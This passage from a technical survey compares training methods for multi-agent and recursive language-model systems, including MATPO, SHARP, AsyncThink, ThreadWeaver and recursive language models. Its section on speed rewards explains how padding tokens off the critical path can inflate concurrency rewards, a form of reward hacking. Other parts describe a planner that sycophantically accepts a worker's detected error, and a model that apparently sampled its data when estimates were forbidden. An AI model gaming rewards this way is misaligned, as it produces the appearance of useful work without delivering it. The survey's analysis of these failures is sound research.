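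Planners are easier to compare than workers because they all start from the same prompt. *Stronger-MAS*, another method for training teams of language models, points out that GRPO's grouping assumptions fail when prompts differ by role and turn. A worker in one attempt may have a much easier subtask than the corresponding worker in another, so comparing their rewards directly could mislead.

### How much the workers contributed

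The main objection to broadcasting is that it rewards workers regardless of what they contributed. SHARP tries to correct this by removing one worker's part from a finished rollout, leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the answer is still correct. A worker gets positive credit if the answer becomes wrong without its part, and negative credit if the answer becomes right. SHARP adds this credit to the broadcast reward, along with a score for valid tool calls.

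After training with SHARP, 12.96% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. Removing any one of the others, about five calls in six, left the result unchanged. This measure probably understates how useful workers are. If two workers find the same date, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit even though the planner needed one of them. Still, the low percentages suggest that broadcasting often reinforces work that did not affect the answer.

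*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports a modest advantage for individual credit in tests with Qwen3-8B. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, SHARP scored 50.76% and MATPO scored 47.00%. On FRAMES, another test of research questions, the scores differed by 0.19 points.

### Results against a single agent

Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a filtered version of MuSiQue. They compared MATPO with a single agent that did its own web searches and was trained with ordinary GRPO. They tested on FRAMES; WebWalkerQA, which involves finding information on websites; and GAIA-text, a set of 103 text-only questions for general assistants.

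Two later papers also make this comparison. *MATPO-PR* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving three of the original researchers, repeats the experiment, and the SHARP paper reports its own version with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Comparison | Agent | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 14B | Single agent, GRPO | 32.16 | 30.14 | 56.22 |
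| Original, 14B | MATPO | 42.60 | 33.00 | 63.64 |
| Repeat, 14B | Single agent, GRPO | 33.89 | 28.97 | 57.34 |
| Repeat, 14B | MATPO | 36.89 | 30.29 | 62.14 |
| SHARP paper, 8B | Single agent, untrained | 27.48 | 6.77 | 28.48 |
| SHARP paper, 8B | Planner and workers, untrained | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 |
| SHARP paper, 8B | Single agent, GRPO | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 |
| SHARP paper, 8B | MATPO | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 |

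MATPO's average relative improvement over the single agent was 18.38% in the original experiment and about 7% in the repeat. Its lead on GAIA-text shrank from around 11 questions to 3. *MATPO-PR* attributes the changed scores mainly to changes in the agents' search service. The length of training may matter too. The original runs lasted 180 steps, and after step 120 the single agent got worse on GAIA-text and FRAMES while MATPO kept improving. The repeat stopped at step 120, before that difference could appear.

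Mo and colleagues attribute the single agent's decline to web search, which sometimes returns nothing useful. A planner can respond by sending out another worker. The results with the smaller model fit the idea that a model has to learn to use its workers well. Before training, adding workers raised the score by only 0.05 points on GAIA-text and 3.7 on FRAMES. After training, the difference was 3.7 points on GAIA-text and 6.9 on FRAMES.

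All of these comparisons use a single-agent baseline with no sub-calls, so they test whether having sub-calls helps, not whether treating them as agents does. Testing that would require keeping the planner and workers and changing how training treats them, for example by updating the model only on the planner's tokens. None of the paper's training curves comes from such a run.

The curves compare different ways of passing information between planner and workers. When a worker wrote no final report, the planner received the raw end of its output, which might contain an unfinished tool call or pages of reasoning, and accuracy on GAIA-text was lower. Mo and colleagues also report a substantial gain from repeating the user's question to the worker (the recap). The size of this effect is unclear because the curve they name as the comparison is labeled a single agent in the figure's legend. The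 closest match is MATPO without the recap, but that version also differed in which websites its searches could return.

The follow-up adds a reward for correct trial answers, which the planner makes after each worker returns, using what it knows so far. This raised MATPO's scores in the repeat experiment to 40.90% on GAIA-text, 33.09% on WebWalkerQA and 64.20% on FRAMES. Because the added reward depends on the planner's answers, it still doesn't measure how well a worker did its own assignment.

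### A planner that spots an error and accepts it

Mo and colleagues include the full text of one failed rollout from a partly trained model. The question is about a legal website, and the first step is to find the fifth set of US federal rules in alphabetical order. A worker returns the bankruptcy rules, based on a list that places them after the rules of evidence. The planner detects that "bankruptcy" should come before "civil", which would make the rules of evidence fifth. It then writes, "I must proceed with the information provided, even if it might be incorrect", and sends a second worker to search the bankruptcy rules. When that search fails, the planner goes back to the rules of evidence and gives a wrong answer from memory.

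The researchers suspect that the message format is part of the cause. The software presents worker reports to the planner as messages from the user, and models tend to go along with what users tell them. The researchers propose trying other formats but haven't tested the idea. Training on the final answer could also explain the behavior. The planner can't look at the website itself, so if worker reports are usually more accurate than its own guesses, this training would teach it to trust them.

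*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment that could help distinguish these explanations. It pairs factual questions with a statement supporting a wrong answer, which comes either from the user or from another source. If a model adopts the wrong answer equally often in both cases, relabeling the worker reports would probably help little.

Broadcasting would make this kind of error harder to correct in training. If such an attempt failed while other attempts at the same question succeeded, every token the planner wrote would get a negative advantage, including those that correctly identified the worker's mistake.

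## Thread spawning: parallel sub-calls with a shared reward

In Context-Folding and MATPO, the main thread usually waits while one sub-call works. A model can also start several sub-calls at once, which researchers call *threads*, a term borrowed from operating systems. The main attraction is speed. A model writes one token after another, so extra hardware does little to speed up a single long chain of reasoning, but it can run several shorter chains at the same time.

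### From prompting to training

*THREAD* (Schroeder, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) used only examples in the prompt to get existing models to start further runs of themselves, called child threads. A child began with the last line of its parent's text, returned whatever it printed at the end, and could start children of its own. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, GPT-3.5 completed 95.5% of the tasks this way, compared with 53.7% when it worked through each task in a single context. In these experiments, parent threads always waited for their children to finish. The method did not update the models' weights, so there was no need to divide credit between parent and child.

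That question arises in Adaptive Parallel Reasoning (APR), which Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*. They used the number game Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 10 from 1, 4, 6 and 8 with (8 − 6) × (4 + 1).

The main thread calls "spawn" with a list of messages, one for each child. Each child receives only its own message and searches the part of the problem that message describes. It finishes by calling "join" with a return message. In Countdown, a child returns only the solution if it finds one, and no solution otherwise. The main thread resumes when all the children have finished.

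Pan and colleagues first trained a small model, with 228 million parameters, to imitate 500,000 searches by a conventional program that chose more or less at random where to spawn. They then trained it using GRPO, with five attempts per problem and a reward for a correct final solution. Parents and children share the weights being updated, and no child gets its own score. A child that searched a dead end therefore shares the credit when a sibling finds the answer.

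The next table compares APR with models trained to search in a single thread.

| What the comparison holds equal | Single-thread search | APR |
|---|---|---|
| Context limit of 4,096 tokens | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| About 20,000 tokens in total | 66.6% | 80.1% |
| About 5 seconds per problem | 57.3% | 75.2% |

The first comparison favors APR, because each of its threads has its own 4,096 tokens. After reinforcement learning, APR used about eight child threads and roughly 16,000 tokens per problem. The second comparison is fairer, since the single-thread model could use its 20,000 tokens for seven separate attempts and a majority vote. In the third, APR ran on eight GPUs, one for the main thread and the rest for the child threads. The second comparison, and apparently the third, used models trained only to imitate the search program.

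Reinforcement learning then raised APR's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, while the average number of children rose from 6.1 to 8.2. To find out whether the model had learned to search better or only to search more, Pan and colleagues made it use ten children both before and after this training. Accuracy was 83.2% before and 83.3% after. Training with the shared reward had led the main thread to start more children, but the children had hardly improved. A reward for each child might not have helped much, since a child in Countdown often fails because its part of the problem contains no solution.

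### AsyncThink: an organizer that keeps working

*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong et al., 2025) describes AsyncThink, a more flexible system from Microsoft Research. The main thread, or *organizer*, starts a sub-call by writing a "Fork" with a sub-query. A *worker* begins on it while the organizer continues to think or starts another worker. When the organizer needs a result, it writes a "Join" for that worker and waits if the worker is still busy.

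A worker's prompt contains general instructions and the sub-query, but none of the organizer's reasoning. Workers can't start other workers, so the depth is 1. The developers also set a capacity *c* that includes the organizer, so at most *c* − 1 workers can run at a time.

Training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes examples of organizers and workers, and the model learns to imitate their format. GPT-4o nearly always either joined each worker before starting the next or started all the workers and then joined them all. Chi and colleagues wanted the model to explore more widely, so they generated random sequences of Forks and Joins and told GPT-4o to follow them. After this stage, the model could use the format but solved almost nothing. The second stage is reinforcement learning.

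### Measuring time along the critical path

Chi and colleagues measure speed by *critical-path latency*, the smallest number of token-writing steps that must happen one after another. It ignores differences in hardware and the time that tools take. If *l<sub>i</sub>* is the step at which the organizer gets past its *i*-th Join, then

$$l_i = \max\big(l_{i-1} + f_i,\ \ s_i + q_i\big)$$

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens the organizer writes between the previous Join and this one, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the step at which the organizer finished the matching Fork, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens the worker writes. The first term is the step at which the organizer requests the result, and the second is the step at which the result is ready.

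In the bridge rollout, the organizer writes 100 tokens, A writes 300 and B writes 600. Suppose the organizer finishes the Fork for A at step 20 and the Fork for B at step 40, then asks for A's result at step 50. A finishes at step 20 + 300 = 320, so the organizer waits until then. It writes 10 more tokens and asks for B's result at step 330. B finishes at step 40 + 600 = 640. The organizer then writes its last 40 tokens and answers at step 680, so the rollout's 1,000 tokens take only 680 steps.

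### Rewards for accuracy, format and concurrency

The *accuracy reward* is 1 or 0 for a problem with one answer. If a problem asks for several solutions, the reward is the fraction the model found. A *format error*, such as starting too many workers or joining one that doesn't exist, replaces the rollout's whole reward with a fixed penalty.

The *concurrency reward* depends on how many runs are active at once. Chi and colleagues average the number of active runs, *a<sub>t</sub>*, over the *T* steps of the critical path, then divide by the capacity and apply a cap τ:

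$$\eta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t, \qquad R_\eta = \frac{\min(\eta/c,\ \tau)}{\tau}, \qquad R = R_A + \lambda R_\eta$$

*R<sub>A</sub>* is the accuracy reward, and λ sets the weight of concurrency. The paper defines *a<sub>t</sub>* as the number of active workers, but the organizer must count too, because the results include ratios above 50% with a capacity of 2. Each active run writes one token per step, so η is total tokens divided by latency. In the bridge rollout, η is 1,000 / 680 ≈ 1.47. With a capacity of 3, η/*c* is 0.49, and with a cap of 0.6 the concurrency reward is about 0.82.

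Chi and colleagues added the cap because a model can usually learn to keep workers busy more easily than to answer correctly. Concurrency above the cap adds no reward. But the model still receives the concurrency reward when its answer is wrong. If every attempt at a problem fails without a format error, the rewards differ only in concurrency, so training favors the failed attempts that kept more workers busy.

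### One unit for the reward, one loss per token

AsyncThink describes a team of an organizer and workers, but its training treats their work as one rollout. Chi and colleagues combine the text from the organizer and all its workers into a single unit, in which every token shares the same reward and advantage. They also describe the episode as covering all of this text, so a worker has no episode of its own.

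As in Context-Folding, a return message counts toward the loss, the quantity that training reduces, only where the model wrote it. After the Join, the software pastes A's report into the organizer's text, and Chi and colleagues mask that copy to exclude it from the organizer's loss. They still train the organizer on the opening Join tag, because the organizer wrote it to request the result.

Leaving the copy unmasked would count the report twice and also teach the model to state a date it had not looked up. Training on a successful rollout makes each token more likely given the text before it. In A's context, the text before the opening date includes the search that found it, but in the organizer's context it includes only a request for the date. The software normally supplies the text at that point, but the same weights also do the workers' job, so the habit could carry over. The derivation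 for MATPO also showed that the correct gradient does not include the extra term.

### What AsyncThink gained

Chi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a harder version of Countdown that asks for four different solutions. AsyncThink found all four in 89.0% of problems, while two baselines without Forks scored 68.6% and 70.5%. They trained another version on mathematics and compared it with models limited to about 2,000 tokens per attempt, measuring latency in tokens.

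| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | Latency | AMC 2023 accuracy | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35.3% | 2,048 | 67.0% | 2,001 |
| Four attempts and a vote | 38.7% | 2,048 | 72.8% | 2,031 |
| AsyncThink | 38.7% | 1,468 | 73.3% | 1,460 |

AsyncThink matched the vote in 28% less time. The scores are low for competition mathematics because the limits were tight, with only 512 tokens for each worker. The result shows that a trained organizer can use short pieces of reasoning well, but not that the advantage would hold with longer ones.

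Some of what AsyncThink learned also transferred to a new task. After training only on Countdown, it solved 89.4% of small Sudoku puzzles, while two independent attempts with a vote solved 84.2% and took about 30% longer.

Chi and colleagues then removed parts of the training one at a time:

| Version | Countdown accuracy | Latency | AMC accuracy | AMC concurrency (η/*c*) | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
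| Full training | 89.0% | 4,525 | 73.3% | 44.8% | 1,460 |
| No concurrency reward | 85.3% | 6,251 | 71.3% | 26.1% | 1,933 |
| No format stage | 64.8% | 3,434 | 54.9% | 25.0% | 1,008 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1,988 | 3.6% | 33.3% | 1,397 |

On the AMC problems, the capacity was 4, so a run with only one thread active at any time has a concurrency of 25%. Without the concurrency reward, the model reached 26.1%, so it had almost stopped working in parallel. On those problems, a reward for correct answers did little to encourage the use of workers at the same time. The model that skipped the format stage wrote Forks but never learned to overlap them. Every version that went through reinforcement learning used the shared advantage, so we can't tell from this experiment whether workers would learn more from rewards of their own.

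### ThreadWeaver: branching inside one trajectory

*ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Meta and UC Berkeley released in December 2025, applies parallel threads to much longer reasoning. The main thread writes a short outline for each part of the work, and the software then starts one thread per outline. Each thread can read everything the main thread has written, including its siblings' outlines, but not what the siblings are writing. Running the threads in parallel saves time, but it doesn't keep the main thread's context short, because the software adds their full text to that context when they have all finished.

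Lian and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 rewrote 959 of the model's own solutions so that independent parts ran in parallel, and the model learned from these. It then generated solutions in the new format, and the researchers trained it on 17,491 that were correct and well formed. Finally, they used a variant of GRPO called P-GRPO with this reward for a correct answer:

$$r = 1 + \min\left(0.5\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right),\ 0.2\right)$$

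*L*<sub>total</sub> is the number of tokens in the rollout, and *L*<sub>longest</sub> is the number on its critical path. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however fast it was. A slow correct answer gets 1, and a highly parallel correct answer gets at most 1.2.

P-GRPO gives every thread the same advantage and counts each generated token once, as AsyncThink does. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and four earn a reward of 1.2 while four earn 1.1. Ordinary GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1, as large as if half had been wrong. Without the division, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. Small differences in a secondary reward caused the same trouble in MATPO, where a few malformed tool calls could turn a correct attempt into a strongly negative example. ThreadWeaver's accuracy on the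 2024 AIME was 74.8% with the division and 79.9% without it.

The next table compares ThreadWeaver with the same base model trained to reason in a single thread. For the single-thread model, latency equals total length.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, single thread | Accuracy, ThreadWeaver | Latency, single thread | Latency, ThreadWeaver | Total tokens, ThreadWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 79.9% | 19,400 | 16,900 | 21,100 |
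| AIME 2025 | 61.6% | 60.5% | 24,600 | 24,000 | 27,300 |
| Minerva Math | 43.9% | 43.7% | 10,600 | 7,300 | 8,400 |
| Average of six | 72.2% | 71.9% | 15,100 | 13,200 | 15,800 |

ThreadWeaver was about as accurate as the single-thread model, and its critical path was 13% shorter on average. Only part of that reduction came from working in parallel. On Minerva Math, where it gained the most, ThreadWeaver also wrote a fifth fewer tokens in total. On AIME 2025, its threads overlapped considerably, but outlines and repeated work used up nearly all the time saved. In a test on 50 problems, the parallel version took 142 seconds per problem on four graphics processors, while the version without parallel threads took 162 seconds on one.

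### One agent with threads, or an organization of agents

AsyncThink and ThreadWeaver use nearly the same update, but their developers describe them differently. Lian and colleagues write that ThreadWeaver's branching and joining happen "inside" a single trajectory. Chi and colleagues call AsyncThink an organization of agents. They define an agent as a model that performs actions one after another, like one core of a processor. By that definition, two simultaneous runs must be two agents, even if they share a reward.

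Both labels can apply to the same system. Lian and colleagues, discussing future work at the end of their paper, interpret their own system as multi-agent, with each thread acting as an independent agent.

*Self-Manager* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its sub-calls as threads in a single agent, the opposite label from AsyncThink's, although they are at least as separate as AsyncThink's. Each subthread has its own context, and the main thread keeps working while subthreads run. The main thread sees an updated list of the subthreads' tasks and states, and it can stop a subthread that no longer seems useful. In the paper's comparisons, "multi-agent" refers to fixed pipelines of predefined agents, so a system that creates its own subthreads as needed counts as a single agent. Self-Manager is a method for running agents, not training them, and its label implies nothing about how to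 assign reward.

### Siblings that cannot see each other

When sub-calls run in parallel, one can't use another's result. In Context-Folding, branch B can read branch A's message before it starts and may notice a mistake. If A and B run at the same time, only the main thread can compare their results.

Siblings may also repeat each other's work. In a ThreadWeaver rollout described by Lian and colleagues, one thread was supposed to calculate the number of zeros at the end of 42 factorial and the other to check the method on smaller numbers, but both threads did both tasks. The answer was correct, so a shared advantage would reinforce the duplicated work along with the rest. Duplication would be easier to avoid if parallel runs could read each other's unfinished text, which some researchers allow through shared attention caches (*Second Thought*, 2026).

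Some overlap is useful. In *Parason*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish *subtask parallelism*, where the answer needs every branch, from *trial parallelism*, where branches test competing ideas. They found that trials made up most of the steps that could run in parallel in nine models' reasoning on the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (65.5% for DeepSeek-V4).

This distinction affects how a local reward would work. The two bridge searches are subtasks, so a checker could score the date each one returns. In a trial, most branches are expected to fail, and one that rules out a bad idea may have done its job well. A local reward for finding the answer would penalize that branch. A shared reward would credit it if a sibling succeeded, but would also credit a branch that did nothing useful.

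Current coding agents can struggle to use parallel sub-calls well. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes "pseudo-concurrency", in which many sub-agents run at once but the work that determines when the task finishes still happens in sequence. In some other failures, the main agent ran out of time before it had collected the results it needed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) measured gains of about 1 to 5 points over a single agent, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

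### When speed is part of the reward

A concurrency reward can rise without the user getting an answer any sooner. Suppose worker A in the AsyncThink example pads its search from 300 tokens to 600. A now finishes at step 620, before B does, so the answer still arrives at step 680. But the rollout contains 1,300 tokens instead of 1,000, so η/*c* rises from 0.49 to 0.64 and the concurrency reward rises from 0.82 to its maximum of 1. ThreadWeaver's formula has the same weakness, because extra tokens off the critical path increase *L*<sub>total</sub> and leave *L*<sub>longest</sub> unchanged. Both formulas compare a rollout's critical path with its own total tokens, not with the time a single thread would have needed.

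Lian and colleagues report no clear evidence that ThreadWeaver learned to exploit this. They credit its initial training on sensible examples, a limit of 40,000 tokens per rollout and the small size of the speed reward. Another safeguard is to remove the reward partway through training. According to Zhang, the developers of the Kimi models did this when they trained a main agent to use sub-agents. Early in training, when the model had not yet learned to start sub-agents, they gave extra rewards for parallel work and for sub-agents that finished. They later removed these rewards so that the model could not collect them by starting too many sub-agents.

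Credit for speed is also harder to divide among sub-calls than credit for correctness. A checker can verify A's date without any information about B, but whether A's speed matters depends on B. If A finishes 100 tokens sooner, the user still waits until step 680, while the same saving in B brings the answer forward to step 580. Recursive Agent Optimization, which also allows parallel calls, scores each call on its own task. That score can measure whether A found the right date, but a reward for reducing the user's wait has to depend on the whole rollout.

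## Recursive language models: the whole system as one model

In the systems described so far, the main thread writes out the instruction for every sub-call, which limits how many it can start. In a *recursive language model*, or RLM, the main thread writes a short program, and a loop in that program can make thousands of sub-calls. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed the design to handle prompts too long for a context window. It treats the main thread, its program and all the sub-calls together as one language model.

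### A prompt held as a variable

An RLM's software starts a Python session and stores the user's prompt there as a variable, a named piece of data that code can read. The main thread, which the paper calls the root, receives only the prompt's length, a short excerpt from its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest.

The main thread then works in rounds. It writes code that searches the prompt, prints parts of it or splits it into pieces. The code can also call a function that sends text to a language model in a new context and stores the reply in a variable. After each round, the main thread receives a shortened version of whatever the code printed. It finishes by writing an answer or naming a variable that contains one.

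In Context-Folding and MATPO, a sub-call's return message always enters the main thread's context. In an RLM, the message can stay in the Python session, where code can combine it with hundreds of others. The final answer can therefore include text that the main thread neither wrote nor read. If the context holds 200,000 tokens and each round adds 4,000, the main thread can run at most 50 rounds, but each round can start any number of sub-calls.

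At depth 1, a sub-call is a single request to a model, with no Python session of its own. At greater depths, it can be a full RLM that writes code and makes further sub-calls. Sub-calls can also go to a different model, as in the GPT-5 experiments, where the smaller GPT-5-mini handled them.

### Counting categories in a long list

One task in OOLONG, a long-context benchmark, gives the system a list of 3,182 general-knowledge questions. The system has to determine whether more of them call for a description or abstract concept than for a number. The list has no category labels, and a keyword search can't supply them reliably, so the system has to classify each question by its meaning.

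Zhang and colleagues show how Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model from Alibaba, handled this task. It printed the first few lines to see the format and split the prompt at the line breaks. It then wrote a function that asked a sub-call to assign questions to categories, and a loop that sent the questions in batches of 30 and counted the replies. One step made 382 sub-calls, and the whole run cost $0.38. The model correctly answered that the description category was less common than the number category. But the counting loop shown in the paper stops after 1,000 questions, so the model appears to have relied on a sample even though the task forbade estimates.

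In another rollout, the same model had to list all pairs of users who had asked certain kinds of questions. Sub-calls classified the questions, and code built the pairs and stored them in a variable. The model then repeated the work five times and wrote a different, wrong answer instead of returning the stored list. If the stored list was correct, only the main thread made a mistake, but broadcasting would have penalized the sub-calls too.

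### Scores and costs

The next table shows the GPT-5 results, with the average cost per task in parentheses where the paper reports it. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about software projects. Each BrowseComp-Plus prompt contains 1,000 documents, or 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG-Pairs tasks require lists of pairs like the one above. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, had the prompt in a file.

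| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode with a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, no sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
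| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the gain comes from keeping the prompt out of the context. An RLM without sub-calls gets nearly all of that gain, and OpenCode does slightly better than an RLM at depth 1. Sub-calls help more on the OOLONG tasks, where the system has to judge almost every line. These two benchmarks have just 50 and 20 tasks, so only the larger differences mean much.

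Costs vary widely between runs. On OOLONG at depth 2, a run cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. The median RLM run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few long runs in which the RLM had trouble finding an answer raised its average above GPT-5's.

### Training the main thread by imitation

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, to work this way. They had Qwen3-Coder-480B act as the main thread on 750 long-document tasks, with the untrained Qwen3-8B answering its sub-calls. From the resulting 2,250 rollouts, they dropped those that scored zero or ended after one round, leaving 1,072.

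They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the larger model's main thread, one round at a time. If *y<sub>t</sub>* is what the main thread wrote in round *t* and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history it could see, training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{kept rollouts}}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

The formula has no reward or advantage. The final score only determined which rollouts to keep, and the model never trained on failures as negative examples. The sum also leaves out everything the sub-calls wrote, so this training treats the sub-calls as part of the environment.

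Zhang and colleagues left them out because a sub-call at depth 1 is an ordinary request, such as classifying a question, which a general-purpose model can already handle. Deciding how to split the prompt and when to make a sub-call is harder. Some of the training addressed a simpler problem, the larger model's misuse of the two commands for giving a final answer. It misused one in 16% of rounds and the other in 13%, so the researchers used a program to correct these mistakes before training.

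The trained model scored a median of 28.3% higher on the four benchmarks than the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same setup, and it ran more than three times as fast. Training took 48 hours of computing on an H100, an Nvidia data-center processor.

### Reinforcement learning on the main thread

Prime Intellect, a company that develops open training software, argued that models should learn to manage their own context end to end through reinforcement learning, and adopted the RLM to do this. Zhang and colleagues used the company's software for a first small experiment, in which they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce passages in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model also improved on texts of up to a million tokens. They do not specify whether the update included the sub-calls.

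In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) train RLMs with GRPO and apply the update only to the main thread. For comparison, they also train Pi, a coding agent with sub-agents, and update both the main thread and the sub-agents.

Updating only the main thread leaves out part of the gradient derived for MATPO. Suppose for a moment that the main thread has weights θ<sub>m</sub>, the sub-calls have weights θ<sub>s</sub>, and *J* is the expected reward. If both sets of weights are really the same θ, the full gradient is

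$$\nabla J(\theta) = \left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_m}\right|_{\theta} + \left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_s}\right|_{\theta}$$

Main-thread training uses only the first term, which is the correct gradient for a model that calls a frozen copy of itself. If the updated model also answers the sub-calls, the gradient is missing the second term.

Sub-calls, which the training doesn't apply to directly, can contain most of the text the model writes. In evaluation runs before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote an average of about 16,000 tokens in the main thread and 219,000 in sub-calls. After training on short tasks, it wrote only 50,000 tokens in sub-calls, partly because it made fewer of them. The average reply also fell from about 314 tokens to 120, although replies were never trained directly. The main thread may have learned to ask for shorter answers, or the shared weights may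 have changed how the model replied.

The missing term mattered little when the sub-calls were already accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The RLM's scores on the long versions closely tracked its training scores. The same model without an RLM often learned the short versions better, but improved much less on the long ones. The main thread could reuse nearly the same program for a longer prompt, while each sub-call still received a short, familiar piece. On OOLONG, the sub-calls were similarly accurate in training and testing. Pi transferred less well than the RLM on such tasks, but the two differed in both their tools and which calls the update covered, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training the sub-agents.

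The researchers then tested on eight harder benchmarks, this time with Qwen3.8-27B. The table compares several ways of training the model as an RLM. The synthetic tasks called for the same strategies as the benchmarks.

| Training | Average score | Rollouts with any sub-calls | Rounds per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 43.2% | 18.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, short tasks | 48.5 | 42.4% | 16.9 |
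| Reinforcement learning, synthetic tasks | 52.9 | 45.2% | 16.1 |
| Imitation, synthetic tasks | 58.5 | 97.4% | 6.5 |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed how often the model used sub-calls, while imitation made it use them almost every time. For imitation, the researchers gave the model a hint containing a suitable program, then trained it on its successful rollouts. The resulting model, RLM-27B, learned from 8,015 main-thread rollouts and, for one benchmark, 1,465 sub-call rollouts. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the synthetic training tasks using separate examples from each benchmark, so the higher scores partly reflect preparation for those kinds of task.

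For three of the benchmarks, some of the training tasks used fake sub-calls. When the main thread made one, the software returned a prepared answer without running a model, so the sub-calls in those rollouts were part of the environment. The main thread could still learn which questions to ask and how to combine the answers.

### Trouble at greater depth

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated some of the original RLM experiments with two other models and added tests at recursion depth 2. In S-NIAH, the model must find one fact hidden in a long text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

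| Model and benchmark | Model alone | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered the score in three of the four cases and never raised it. It also took much longer. DeepSeek needed 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one S-NIAH run at depth 2, the system answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead of the made-up "magic number" in the text.

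Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the drops on OOLONG amount to less than two questions. According to Wang, DeepSeek scored 0% on OOLONG because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, even though it had found the answers. Its improvement to 42.1% is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning over long texts.

The original results were mixed too. Greater depth raised GPT-5's OOLONG-Pairs score from 58.0 to 76.0, but depth 2 lowered Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in Qwen3-Coder's code, since every sub-call that writes its own code can introduce more errors.

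Training can make deeper recursion more reliable. The November 2026 study chained four tasks together so that solving one unlocked the next. RLM-27B normally worked through the whole chain in one main thread and completed 55.2% of the chains. When told to solve one task and hand the rest to a sub-call, it completed only 47.2%. After imitating examples of this strategy, it completed 77.5%, at depth 3. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi et al., 2026) instead uses rewards to train recursion beyond depth 1, scoring every call on its own task.

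### A stack of contexts

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a simpler system that has only two operations, call and return. Its state is a *stack*, a list of contexts of which the model sees only the last. When the model writes a call with question *q*, the software adds a new context containing *q*. When the model returns answer *a*, the software removes the current context and adds *a* to the one before it:

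$$[\dots,\ y \cdot \text{call}(q)] \to [\dots,\ y,\ q] \qquad\qquad [\dots,\ p,\ y \cdot \text{return}(a)] \to [\dots,\ p \cdot a]$$

Here *y* is the text before the call or return, and *p* is the context of the caller. In the bridge example, the stack first holds only the main thread's context. Sub-call A then adds its own context to the stack. When A returns, that context is removed and A's date is added to the end of the main thread's context.

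The *local space* is the length of the longest context on the stack, and the *global space* is the total length of all the contexts. If the main thread holds 2,000 tokens while A's context grows to 5,000, the local space is 5,000 tokens and the global space is 7,000. Only the local space has to fit in the context window, because the software can store the waiting contexts elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues prove how much a system can compute when each context has a length proportional to *S*:

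| System | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| One growing context | At most, computations of roughly *S*² steps |
| Summaries, or a fixed number of levels of sub-calls | Computations that need memory proportional to *S* |
| Sub-calls with no limit on depth | Computations of up to 2<sup>O(*S*)</sup> steps |

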